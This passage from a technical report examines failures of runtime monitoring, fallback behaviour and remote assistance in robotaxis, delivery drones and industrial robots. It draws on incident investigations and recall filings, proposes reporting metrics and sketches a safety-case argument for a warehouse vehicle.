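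Needless braking can still cause collisions. Federal investigators opened a case on Cruise after several rear-end crashes that followed hard braking, and closed it in 2024 once the company had recalled its software. A rate 40% below that of human drivers doesn't show how much lower it could be if the cars braked more smoothly.

Injuries to test drivers are more direct evidence, because hard braking can hurt occupants even without a collision. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarizes what TechCrunch found in records from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event. Drivers for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described abrupt stops for nonexistent road debris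 and others when an internal fault shut the automated system down completely.

These cases confirm that nuisance triggers and badly designed fallbacks injure people. The injury records can't be used to calculate a rate because they leave out the miles driven and the number of hard stops that hurt nobody. Zoox says the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet has driven.

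### Drones, warehouses and factories

Incidents involving the other machines enter official records only if they cause much more harm. In the United States, the pilot of a small commercial drone has to report an accident to the aviation regulator only if it causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. If the bridge-inspection drone described earlier lost its link and satellite positioning but landed safely at its alternate site, the pilot would not have to report it. Nor would the pilot have to report a crash into an empty field, even though the drone's recovery function had failed.

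Employers must notify OSHA of a death, a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Less serious injuries go into the employer's own log. These records include neither the 29 needless stops a day in the earlier warehouse fleet calculation nor an arm that halts five centimetres from a worker's hand.

Robot injury counts also cannot be converted into rates, because employers do not report how many hours robots work near people. Ten injuries in a year could mean that a type of robot is dangerous or that it is very common. Injury records may also omit the cause. An arm may strike a technician because its monitor failed or because the technician had switched the monitor off for maintenance, and these accidents need different remedies.

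### Measures that would make fleets comparable

Operators could close most of these gaps by reporting a short list of metrics, measured per mile for road fleets, per flight hour for drones, and per hour of operation near people for robots.

| Gap | Measure |
|---|---|
| Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage | Miles or hours of operation, with time in each degraded mode shown separately |
| Disengagements mixed working monitors with missed hazards | Hazards the monitor missed, counted separately from its own triggers |
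| Hard-braking reports leave out passenger services and do not identify false alarms | All triggers, and the share that reviewers judge needless |
| A fallback that ends safely leaves no record | Every fallback and the place where it ended |
| A car that blocks a lane and then drives on does not count | Total minutes of blocked lane or aisle, however the stop ended |
| The immobilization form has no field for the cause, and its code for several cars covers only 50 metres | The cause, and one event number for all the machines it affected |
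| Crash comparisons leave out crashes between other drivers and injuries from braking | Injuries and crashes that follow an intervention, with or without contact |

Reviewers can estimate the share of needless interventions from a random sample of triggers. Examining every trigger would be hard to sustain, since Teoh and colleagues already call their method of reading every crash report unsustainable as fleets grow, and triggers are far more common than crashes. If reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen triggers and find 30 needless, the true share is probably between 21% and 40%, which is precise enough to distinguish a fleet where a third of interventions are needless from one where nearly all of them are. Someone other than the company should draw the sample, because the company could otherwise pick the triggers that make its monitor look best.

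## Road incidents in which monitoring, fallback or remote help failed

An investigation of a single incident can often show which part of the runtime layer failed, which fleet statistics rarely do. It can establish that a failure mechanism exists, but not how often it occurs. Many of the known causes were reported by the companies themselves, because a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle in the United States writes its own account of the defect for NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator.

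### A false alarm that switched off the driving system

In October 2021, a test car from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. A diagnostic function had mistaken a tiny rounding discrepancy in the location data for an error in the car's position. The automated driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds, according to federal findings quoted by the California State Assembly.

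Computers store most fractions to a limited number of digits, so two copies of the same measurement can differ slightly. If one component stores the car's position along the road as 12.3456 metres and another stores it as 12.35, a check for exact equality reports a fault, even though the 4.4-millimetre difference is irrelevant to driving. A check that tolerates differences of up to 10 centimetres would avoid this false alarm but would also miss real errors that small.

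The false alarm might not have led to a crash if a recovery function had braked the car along its planned path. From 10 m/s, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 2.5 seconds and 12.5 metres. Pony.ai's system shut down without an effective replacement, and a person could hardly have taken over in time. Volunteers in the takeover experiments described earlier needed 2.72 seconds on average.

Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and NHTSA accepted this as a sufficient remedy for the three vehicles in the recall. California revoked the company's permit, then reinstated it in late 2022 with a requirement for a safety driver. The correction prevents this false alarm, but a different one could still shut down the main software, so the car also needs a fallback that can steer and brake without it.

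### Cars that stopped correctly and then moved

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car stopped, then began to pull over before anyone answered its alert, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres).

A recovery function must be safe in every situation where it can take control, and pulling over is never safe with a person under the car. Cruise could not have relied on a remote assistant to prevent the second movement, because a car at walking pace (1.4 m/s) covers six metres in just over four seconds, and an assistant may need ten seconds just to study the scene.

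The crash followed other incidents that August, in which Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. In response, Cruise agreed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to halve its fleet. After the October crash, the DMV withdrew Cruise's permit amid claims that the company had misrepresented what happened by pausing the video before the part that showed the dragging. A recording that ends at the first stop appears to show a successful fallback, so investigators need the full recording and the vehicle's logs. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later ended the robotaxi service.

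A Waymo car also failed to stay stopped and crashed on 8 May 2026, at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which describes the company's recall filing, the car halted at the stop line when an officer signalled it to stop. Something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, six months after the crash, and filed the recall on 19 November.

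This behaviour fits an unlatched design. A latched design would keep the car stopped until the officer waved it on. It would also need a rule for when the officer leaves without doing so, or the car could block the junction indefinitely. A remote assistant could confirm that the officer has left if the camera view is clear enough.

Waymo's cars had a different fault around school buses in 2025. Their software included a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was obstructing the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

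The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

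The feature for avoiding obstruction had existed before September without causing this behaviour, but the new predictions changed when it applied. Engineers can safely retrain a planner without rechecking the safeguard only if the planner's predictions cannot override the rule that keeps the car stopped. A stop for a school bus should therefore end only when the bus's lights are off and its stop arm is retracted, whatever the software predicts.

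### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, two months after that update, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

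This sequence comes from preliminary findings by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency counted six vehicles that passed the stopped bus without crashing, including one that passed before the assistant answered.

The car stopped in time and sent a remote assistant a specific question. The protection failed when the assistant gave a wrong answer and the car accepted it. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the case doesn't support the argument that overseas staff are the main problem with remote assistance.

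Waymo argued in its 2025 recall report that a car passing a stopped school bus can still detect people and avoid them. That is true only if a child comes into view early enough, and the legal duty to wait protects children whom neither a driver nor a sensor can see yet. A car moving at 5 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay travels 5.6 metres before it stops. Even with perfect sensors, it cannot stop in time if a child steps out from in front of the bus three metres ahead of it.

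If the assistant wrongly says that a school bus's signals are off, the car may hit a child, whereas the opposite error may only make the car wait an extra minute. A company could therefore require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. But if both see the same dark or blurred image, they may well make the same mistake. A second camera angle or a few more seconds of video might help more than a second assistant.

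A Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 25 March while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November NHTSA opened a query into whether the 2025 software update had worked. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

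NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion. The software update may have been incomplete, or the later incidents may have had other causes. The January incident had at least one cause that the update did not address, since a person told the car that the signals were inactive.

Reuters reports that the Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Atlanta's public schools documented six, but these counts don't show how often it happens. The rate in Austin would be one in 1,000 if the cars met 19,000 stopped buses during that period, but one in ten if they met only 190. Waymo could calculate the rate by counting every stopped school bus its cars encounter.

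### More questions than the assistants could answer

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but some first sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the cars waited in the road. Cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, which is more than one stop for every five crossings, although some of these stops may have happened away from dark signals.

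Each request was reasonable by itself, because a dark signal is unusual and a brief check by a person takes little staff time on an ordinary day. But the power cut led cars all over the city to request the same check, causing the kind of surge described in the earlier staffing example.

Accounts of the outcome differ. The California State Assembly says that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, says that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. The aggregator's figures are weaker evidence, but if they are right, California's 2026 rules would count the retrieved cars as immobilizations.

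Waymo has since added outage information to its cars' software, which should greatly reduce the number of requests for remote help in the next blackout. The change also removes a human check in some cases, so the software has to handle dark junctions well enough on its own. It would not help with a surge in requests from another cause, such as an earthquake that closes dozens of streets.

A better default action would help in any surge. For example, a car that gets no answer within 30 seconds could turn into a side street and park, although cars at the front of a queue often cannot do this without crossing the junction.

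### A hundred cars that stopped together

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. Police attributed the stops to a "system failure", which could mean anything from a faulty software release to a network fault. Press reports said the cars stopped because they had lost their connection to the company's cloud computers, but this was not an official finding. The incident is strong evidence that one failure can stop a large fleet, but much weaker evidence about how the failure stopped the cars.

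If the press account is right, the monitor in each car may have worked as designed. Braking when a permission signal fails to arrive suits a warehouse vehicle, but on city streets the same rule can let one network fault stop a hundred cars, blocking lanes. Remote assistants could not help, because they need the connection that has failed. Ten roadside crews, each taking 20 minutes per car including travel, would need more than three hours to move 100 cars.

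A robotaxi could instead use its own sensors and a stored map to reach the nearest legal parking place. If each of the 100 cars took five minutes, the fleet would drive about eight hours in total without access to remote help. That is a small exposure for cars that can otherwise drive by themselves, and most would probably reach a better place to stop.

This fallback would be dangerous if a cyberattack or a bad software update had cut the connection and also affected steering or braking. The cars would then be safer stopping at once. The right repair therefore depends on why the connection failed, and a public finding on the cause would help other companies as well as Baidu. Until there is one, other companies can test their own fleets by disconnecting a group of cars on a closed course and recording where each one stops.

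### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Cars also get into danger when they leave their operational design domain and no fallback begins, or when the software detects the problem but its response may be too weak. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed by Waymo on 6 May, describes cars on higher-speed roads that might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. According to Head Topics, an empty car drove into floodwater this way in San Antonio in late April. The software had detected water that might be too deep, but it switched to a degraded mode when it should have stopped the car.

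As an interim remedy, Waymo removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service areas. This reduces exposure to floods, but cars still need to be able to stop for water on the remaining roads, as the Atlanta flood showed two weeks later.

The problems behind the freeway incidents were harder to fix. Waymo began offering freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The table first lists the events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), then the incidents and restrictions of that autumn.

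| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on freeway service |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricts driving again the next day |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software of all recalled cars capable of driverless operation | Service begins to return on 25 June |
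| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame | No restriction announced that day |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco | No restriction announced that day |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | No restriction announced that day |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways | Driverless service and testing stop on California freeways |
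| 17 November | News outlets report a national pause | Waymo stops driverless freeway service in its other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall over closed freeway lanes | Service remains paused while Waymo works on a remedy |

The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could have learned about them before the cars set off. Better closure data can keep cars out of some closures, provided road crews keep to the schedule and report changes. Cars still need onboard detection for closures that begin early, end late or never reach the database.

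Waymo gave two possible reasons for the Bay Area entries: its software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a perception error, but the second can occur even if the car detects every cone, because the planner may steer into the closed lane to avoid another hazard. NASA's design for several monitors ranks the consequences of each violation to handle such conflicts, but a ranking works only if it gives enough weight to the workers who may be behind the cones.

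Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that his Waymo sped up among construction signs and flashing lights in May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and entered a residential neighbourhood. His account suggests that a car can keep driving for some time without an effective fallback.

The June repair covered 3,871 cars. It made them better at recognising work zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help after a car had entered. Slowing down is probably the most important change. If an assistant takes ten seconds to understand the scene, a car travels 290 metres in that time at 65 mph (29 m/s), but 100 metres at 10 m/s. The slower car can also stop itself much sooner if a worker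 appears.

On 6 November, a Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder to get past a police traffic break before police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. This gives crews time to clear debris or a crash ahead.

A traffic break may have no cones or closure signs, and its boundary moves with the patrol car. Waymo's June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That condition may not have been met on Interstate 280. A simpler rule would keep the car behind any police vehicle controlling traffic, even if the software cannot tell why.

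*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's new filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The repair did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced the rate per freeway mile, because Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September and may have driven far more freeway miles in the autumn. Nobody outside the company can calculate how much the repair helped without the freeway mileage for both periods.

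The clustering of incidents also makes it hard to confirm from a few quiet weeks that a repair has worked. The 13 entries in the spring fell on only three dates, because one badly handled closure can affect several cars. If such dates occur randomly at an average of three in 38 days, the fleet must drive for another 38 days without an incident to establish with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all. Confirming a tenfold reduction would take 380 days without an incident. These figures assume the same amount of freeway driving each day and ignore the restrictions during the spring.

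The DMV said the November incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections after May. It called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", as Associated Press (2026) reported. No one was injured, but that does not contradict the DMV's assessment, because a car may have driven through an active work zone when no worker was in its path.

Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system. On 30 November Waymo was still working on the remedy and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the interim.

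The two returns to service fall under different authorities. In June, Waymo's own safety bodies reviewed the incidents, and the company resumed freeway driving nine days after it began updating the software. In California, the DMV must now review evidence that the cars can respond properly to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before it lifts the restriction. The California process is closer to governed degradation because a regulator outside the company decides whether to lift the restriction.

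Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which could supply better evidence than a count of days without an incident. If the test cars met 300 varied and independent closures without trying to enter any of them, the DMV could be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than 1% of similar closures. The tests would have to include night work, missing signs and traffic breaks, and any intervention by a specialist would have to count as a failure if the car would otherwise have entered. Even a 1% failure rate might be too high for a large fleet, because cars that met 1,000 closures a day would enter about ten of them.

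## Drone, warehouse and factory incidents

A drone that shuts off its motors in the air falls, whereas a driverless car that stops in the wrong place can usually wait for help. Warehouse and factory robots can stop much more safely than drones, but the danger often comes when a stopped machine starts moving again.

### Drones that cut their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software upgrade for its MK30 delivery drone near Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms), takes off vertically on six propellers and cruises on wings. One drone dropped its package at a dummy house, returned to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same from 183 feet (56 metres), according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*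 (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting.

The drones measured their height with lidar, a laser sensor. False readings triggered the software's landing detection while the drones were still in the air, and the software shut down the motors. That is the right action after a landing, but here it removed the thrust that any recovery function needs.

The NTSB attributed one of the crashes to an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg described light rain and reported, from NTSB documents, that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. A weather station can miss a light local shower, so the role of rain is uncertain.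 The false altitude is much better established, and two such crashes within four minutes point to a common-cause failure.

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, which were metal prongs underneath the drone that the ground pushed in on landing. Its software accepted a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. The MK30 lacks the switches, and three people familiar with the design told Bloomberg that a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. The old rule would very probably have prevented this shutdown, because both switches would have been open at 66 metres and only the lidar would have indicated a landing. The older drone was not necessarily safer overall, since mud could jam both switches at once.

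Software can also check that a drone has landed by reducing thrust slightly before cutting the power. If thrust falls by a tenth for half a second, a drone on the ground stays still, while a hovering one accelerates downward at about 1 m/s². The drone's motion sensors can detect the difference, and a hovering drone drops only 12 centimetres during the test.

Amazon paused commercial deliveries in January 2025. It said the crashes were not the "primary reason" and attributed the pause to dust around Phoenix, which could in extremely rare cases cause a wrong altitude reading. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that on 12 March the US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved a test plan covering updates to the altitude sensing, and that flights had resumed by the start of April. Amazon told Bloomberg that it now combines several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading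 cannot cause an accident. It declined to describe how these inputs work, so outsiders can't judge whether they are independent.

Test flights alone cannot show that the fault is rare enough for the number of deliveries Amazon plans. Amazon had reported 5,166 test flights by the time of the pause. Even if all of them had used the final software and none had produced a false landing signal, the company could be 95% confident only that the fault occurs in fewer than about one flight in 1,700. At 500 million deliveries a year, Amazon's goal for 2030, that could mean up to about 290,000 failures a year.

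### A fallback landing followed by another take-off

The MK30's main fallback is the "safe contingent landing". When the drone meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, it switches to vertical flight and looks for a clear place to land. Amazon tested this at Pendleton on 21 February 2025 by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above the MK30.

The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but struck the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned ascent, began to oscillate and crashed, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). A recovery function that avoids traffic by descending also has to check for obstacles below.

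The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to stay clear of the cart and did not explain the second ascent. The drone behaved as if it were still flying when it was on the ground, the reverse of the December failure, in which airborne drones behaved as if they were on the ground. A latched design would keep the motors off after a contingent landing until someone had inspected the aircraft. But the latch must engage only after a real landing, or it would repeat the December failure.

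Contingent landings matter more in service than on a test range. According to *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a noise study by the consultancy ESA, the drone touches the ground away from its base only in contingent landings, so these are the landings most likely to happen near strangers. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. It made a contingent landing with damaged propellers, and nobody was hurt. FLYING reports that the FAA opened a probe but the NTSB did not investigate because the event fell below its threshold. If safe outcomes rarely lead to a full investigation, accident reports will make contingent landings look worse than they are.

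### Two collisions with one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The times below come from NTSB factual reports reproduced by NTSB Reports, an independent website, in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) for the first drone and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) for the second.

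| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone climbs and departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet east of the crane |

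Amazon's crews scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up just after the morning scan, about four hours before the next one. The planned flight altitude was about 200 feet and the crane operator estimated the crane's height at 197 feet, so the gap would have been only three feet even if both figures were exact.

The drones flew in daylight and calm air, with ten miles of visibility. Amazon had earlier tested the drone with a crane in its flight path, so engineers had considered this kind of obstacle. In service, the first drone held its course until its data ended. The second descended from 200 feet to about 60 in four seconds, possibly to avoid the crane or because it had hit it. Both drones caught fire on the ground, but nobody was injured.

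The second collision was easier to prevent than the first, because the second drone left more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. When a drone disappears, a fleet monitor could hold every departure on that route until staff know why. If the cause was a faulty radio, the hold would only have delayed a few parcels. The factual reports do not establish when Amazon's staff noticed the loss.

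Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after, following an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, Reuters). The company also added visual inspections for moving obstructions (DroneDJ, *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*). More frequent inspections reduce how long an obstruction goes undetected, but even with hourly scans, a new crane would go unseen for half an hour on average.

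A Pelican Cargo drone crashed after a similar planning error (NTSB Reports, 2026). The planning software contained the wrong height for a group of trees, and the planners had missed one that stood about 15 feet above the rest. The drone's wing hit a tree during the descent. According to the report, lidar or a similar sensor could have detected the tree and aborted the landing, but the drone had none.

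Lidar might have saved this aircraft, but false lidar readings had brought down the two at Pendleton. The harm from a false reading depends on how the software responds. A drone that aborts a landing loses some battery charge and can try again. Cutting the motors allows no second attempt, so that command needs much stronger confirmation.

### A survey drone that lost its positioning

In December 2019, a DJI M600 Pro, a multirotor drone, was flying an automatic route to survey a construction site in Wallsend, north-east England. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that an error involving the satellite positioning and compass put the drone into a mode that required manual control. The pilot tried the return-to-home function, which depends on the positioning that had failed. The drone drifted out of sight beyond some trees, hit the roof of a house and fell into the garden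 without injuring anyone.

The motors still worked, and a pilot who took over at once could have kept the drone away from the houses, but there was little time to do so. In a 7 m/s wind, a drone that no longer holds its position can drift 70 metres while its pilot spends ten seconds working out what has happened. Handing control to a pilot is a weak fallback when the pilot has been watching an automatic flight and rarely flies by hand. Regular practice would help, as would a distinct alarm for when the return function is unavailable.

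### The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse

At Ocado's grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London, robots drive across the top of a large grid and lift containers from the stacks below. Ocado said that a fire broke out there on 16 July 2021 after three robots collided (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). London Fire Brigade was called at 12:42 and had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning (London Fire Brigade, 2021, *Warehouse fire*). About 800 staff had left before the firefighters arrived, and there were no reports of injuries.

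Ocado attributed the fire at its Erith warehouse to a collision between robots. On 27 July, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the fire brigade considered the cause unclear at that stage. The public accounts do not establish what the fleet's control system detected, how quickly it reacted or whether it stopped the whole grid. The repair would depend on these details. A software fault that sent several robots to the same square could have put every robot on the grid at risk, whereas engineers could respond to a broken wheel on one robot by inspecting the others for the same defect.

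The emergency response is better documented. Ocado said the evacuation and sprinklers worked as planned, according to Retail Systems' *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision*. Retail Insight Network reported that the company put the damage at less than 1% of the grid. By contrast, an electrical fault in 2019 led to the total loss of Ocado's Andover warehouse, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*. The two fires had different origins, and two cases are too few to show which precaution limited the damage.

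Stopping the robots would not have put out the fire. If the control system can locate a fire, it may be better to move undamaged robots away before stopping the grid. That would be unwise if the control system had caused the collision, so designers need a separate way to halt the robots when their reported positions cannot be trusted.

Ocado brought the Erith site back in stages. From 18 July, staff delivered orders from a distribution hub at the site, and the first orders picked there left during the following week, according to Ocado Group (2021). This resembles a degraded mode, since the site did useful work before the grid returned to service. The company said the warehouse was in good condition but did not describe the tests the robots had to pass.

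### Restarting a robot with someone inside

In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, who was 20, entered a robot cell with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her, and she died of her injuries. OSHA found that the employer had let workers enter the cell without shutting down the machinery and securing its stored energy.

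Clearing a fault is dangerous because a motionless robot may only be waiting for a signal, such as a sensor's confirmation that a part is in place. A worker who cleans the sensor or straightens the part triggers that signal, and the robot resumes its cycle. An arm moving at 1.5 m/s covers half a metre in a third of a second, which leaves almost no time to step back.

Lockout is the usual protection for workers entering a robot cell. Before going in, each worker puts a personal padlock on the switch that isolates the robot's power, so nobody can restore power until every worker has come out and removed their own lock.

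OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation. The court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution, and to follow a safety compliance plan during three years of probation.

Some jobs, such as teaching the robot a new path, need the power on. Opening the gate normally stops the robot, so technicians switch the cell to manual mode for this work. The arm then moves at no more than 0.25 m/s, and only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the arm. Technicians lose this protection if they leave the cell in automatic mode and bypass the gate's sensor to save time.

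A stop can also come too late to help. In July 1984, a worker at a die-casting plant in Michigan entered the working area of a running robot, apparently to clear scrap metal. The robot pinned him against a steel pole and stalled while still pressing on his chest. He died five days later. When a person is trapped, the recovery function has to release the pressure, and rescuers need a way to move the arm without restarting its program.

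Larry Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths in the US between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of those accidents happened during maintenance. OSHA's technical manual also states that many robot accidents occur during programming, repair, testing, setup or adjustment rather than normal operation.

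Accident summaries are often too short to show reliably what percentage of robot accidents happen during maintenance. The number of deaths also understates how dangerous each hour of maintenance is. Suppose maintenance accounts for half of the deaths but only 2% of the hours people spend near robots. An hour of maintenance would then be 49 times as dangerous as an hour of other work, and a monitor that protects people only in automatic mode would not protect them during maintenance.

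## How a runtime monitor enters a safety case

Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, which was enough only if no crane went up between scans. A company has to state assumptions like this one in its safety case and support them with evidence.

A safety case starts with a top claim about the machine and the context in which it holds. Its writers divide the claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with a test report, a proof or a calculation. They may draw the result as a diagram or write it as prose. In interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 of 19 people who had worked on such cases had used a structured notation, and 13 had used prose.

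### A case for one warehouse vehicle

Suppose a warehouse vehicle travels at up to 1.2 m/s under a learned planner. A certified laser scanner monitors a protective field that reaches 0.95 metres ahead, and the vehicle brakes if anything enters the field. The warehouse runs 50 of these vehicles for 16 hours a day, or 292,000 vehicle-hours a year.

The top claim is that a vehicle hits a person less than once in a million hours, or about once every three and a half years for the whole fleet. The context is a dry, level floor, loads of up to 500 kilograms, and trained staff only. If a roof leak wets the floor or an untrained visitor walks down the aisle, the case no longer applies, even if nobody is hurt.

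*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides a pattern for this kind of argument. The pattern has separate claims about the learned component, the guard that monitors it and the recovery action, followed by an explanation of why the combination is safe. For the warehouse vehicle, the argument could have five sub-claims, with illustrative values.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it | Finding in service that voids it |
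|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: it steers into a person at most once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours of supervised driving without a case | A new rack layout confuses it | Eight stops in a month that each prevented a collision |
| Detection: the scanner detects anyone in its field | Certificate; trials with dummies in dark clothing | A worker leans into the aisle above the scanning plane | A person in the field and no stop |
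| Timing: braking starts within 0.25 seconds | Measurements at full processor load | A software update slows the signal | A longer delay in the logs |
| Recovery: the vehicle brakes at 1.6 m/s² or more and stays stopped until the path is clear | Brake tests with the heaviest load | Worn brakes | A weekly brake test below 1.6 m/s², or a restart with a person in the path |
| Independence: no single cause disables both planner and scanner | Analysis of shared power, wiring and software; injected faults | The planner's software can shrink the scanner's field | A fault that affects both |

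*Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls such doubts "defeaters" and asks engineers to search for them systematically and record how they dealt with each one. Engineers can answer a doubt with new evidence, change the design, or accept it openly as a residual doubt.

The scanner's certificate leaves a serious doubt about people who move into the truck's path. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains that the standard requires a driverless truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, but does not cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path. If a worker steps out half a metre ahead, the example vehicle has only 20 centimetres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the worker at about 0.9 m/s. The company could answer this doubt by limiting the speed to 0.3 m/s beside openings between the racks, so that the vehicle would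 stop there within about 10 centimetres.

### How the monitor changes the argument

If the scanner and brakes prevent 99 of every 100 collisions the planner would otherwise cause, the company has to show that the planner steers into a person less than once in 10,000 hours, rather than the less than once in a million hours required without the scanner. Zheng and colleagues, writing about machines that contain large language or vision models, describe this as separating a controller's capability from its authority over the machine.

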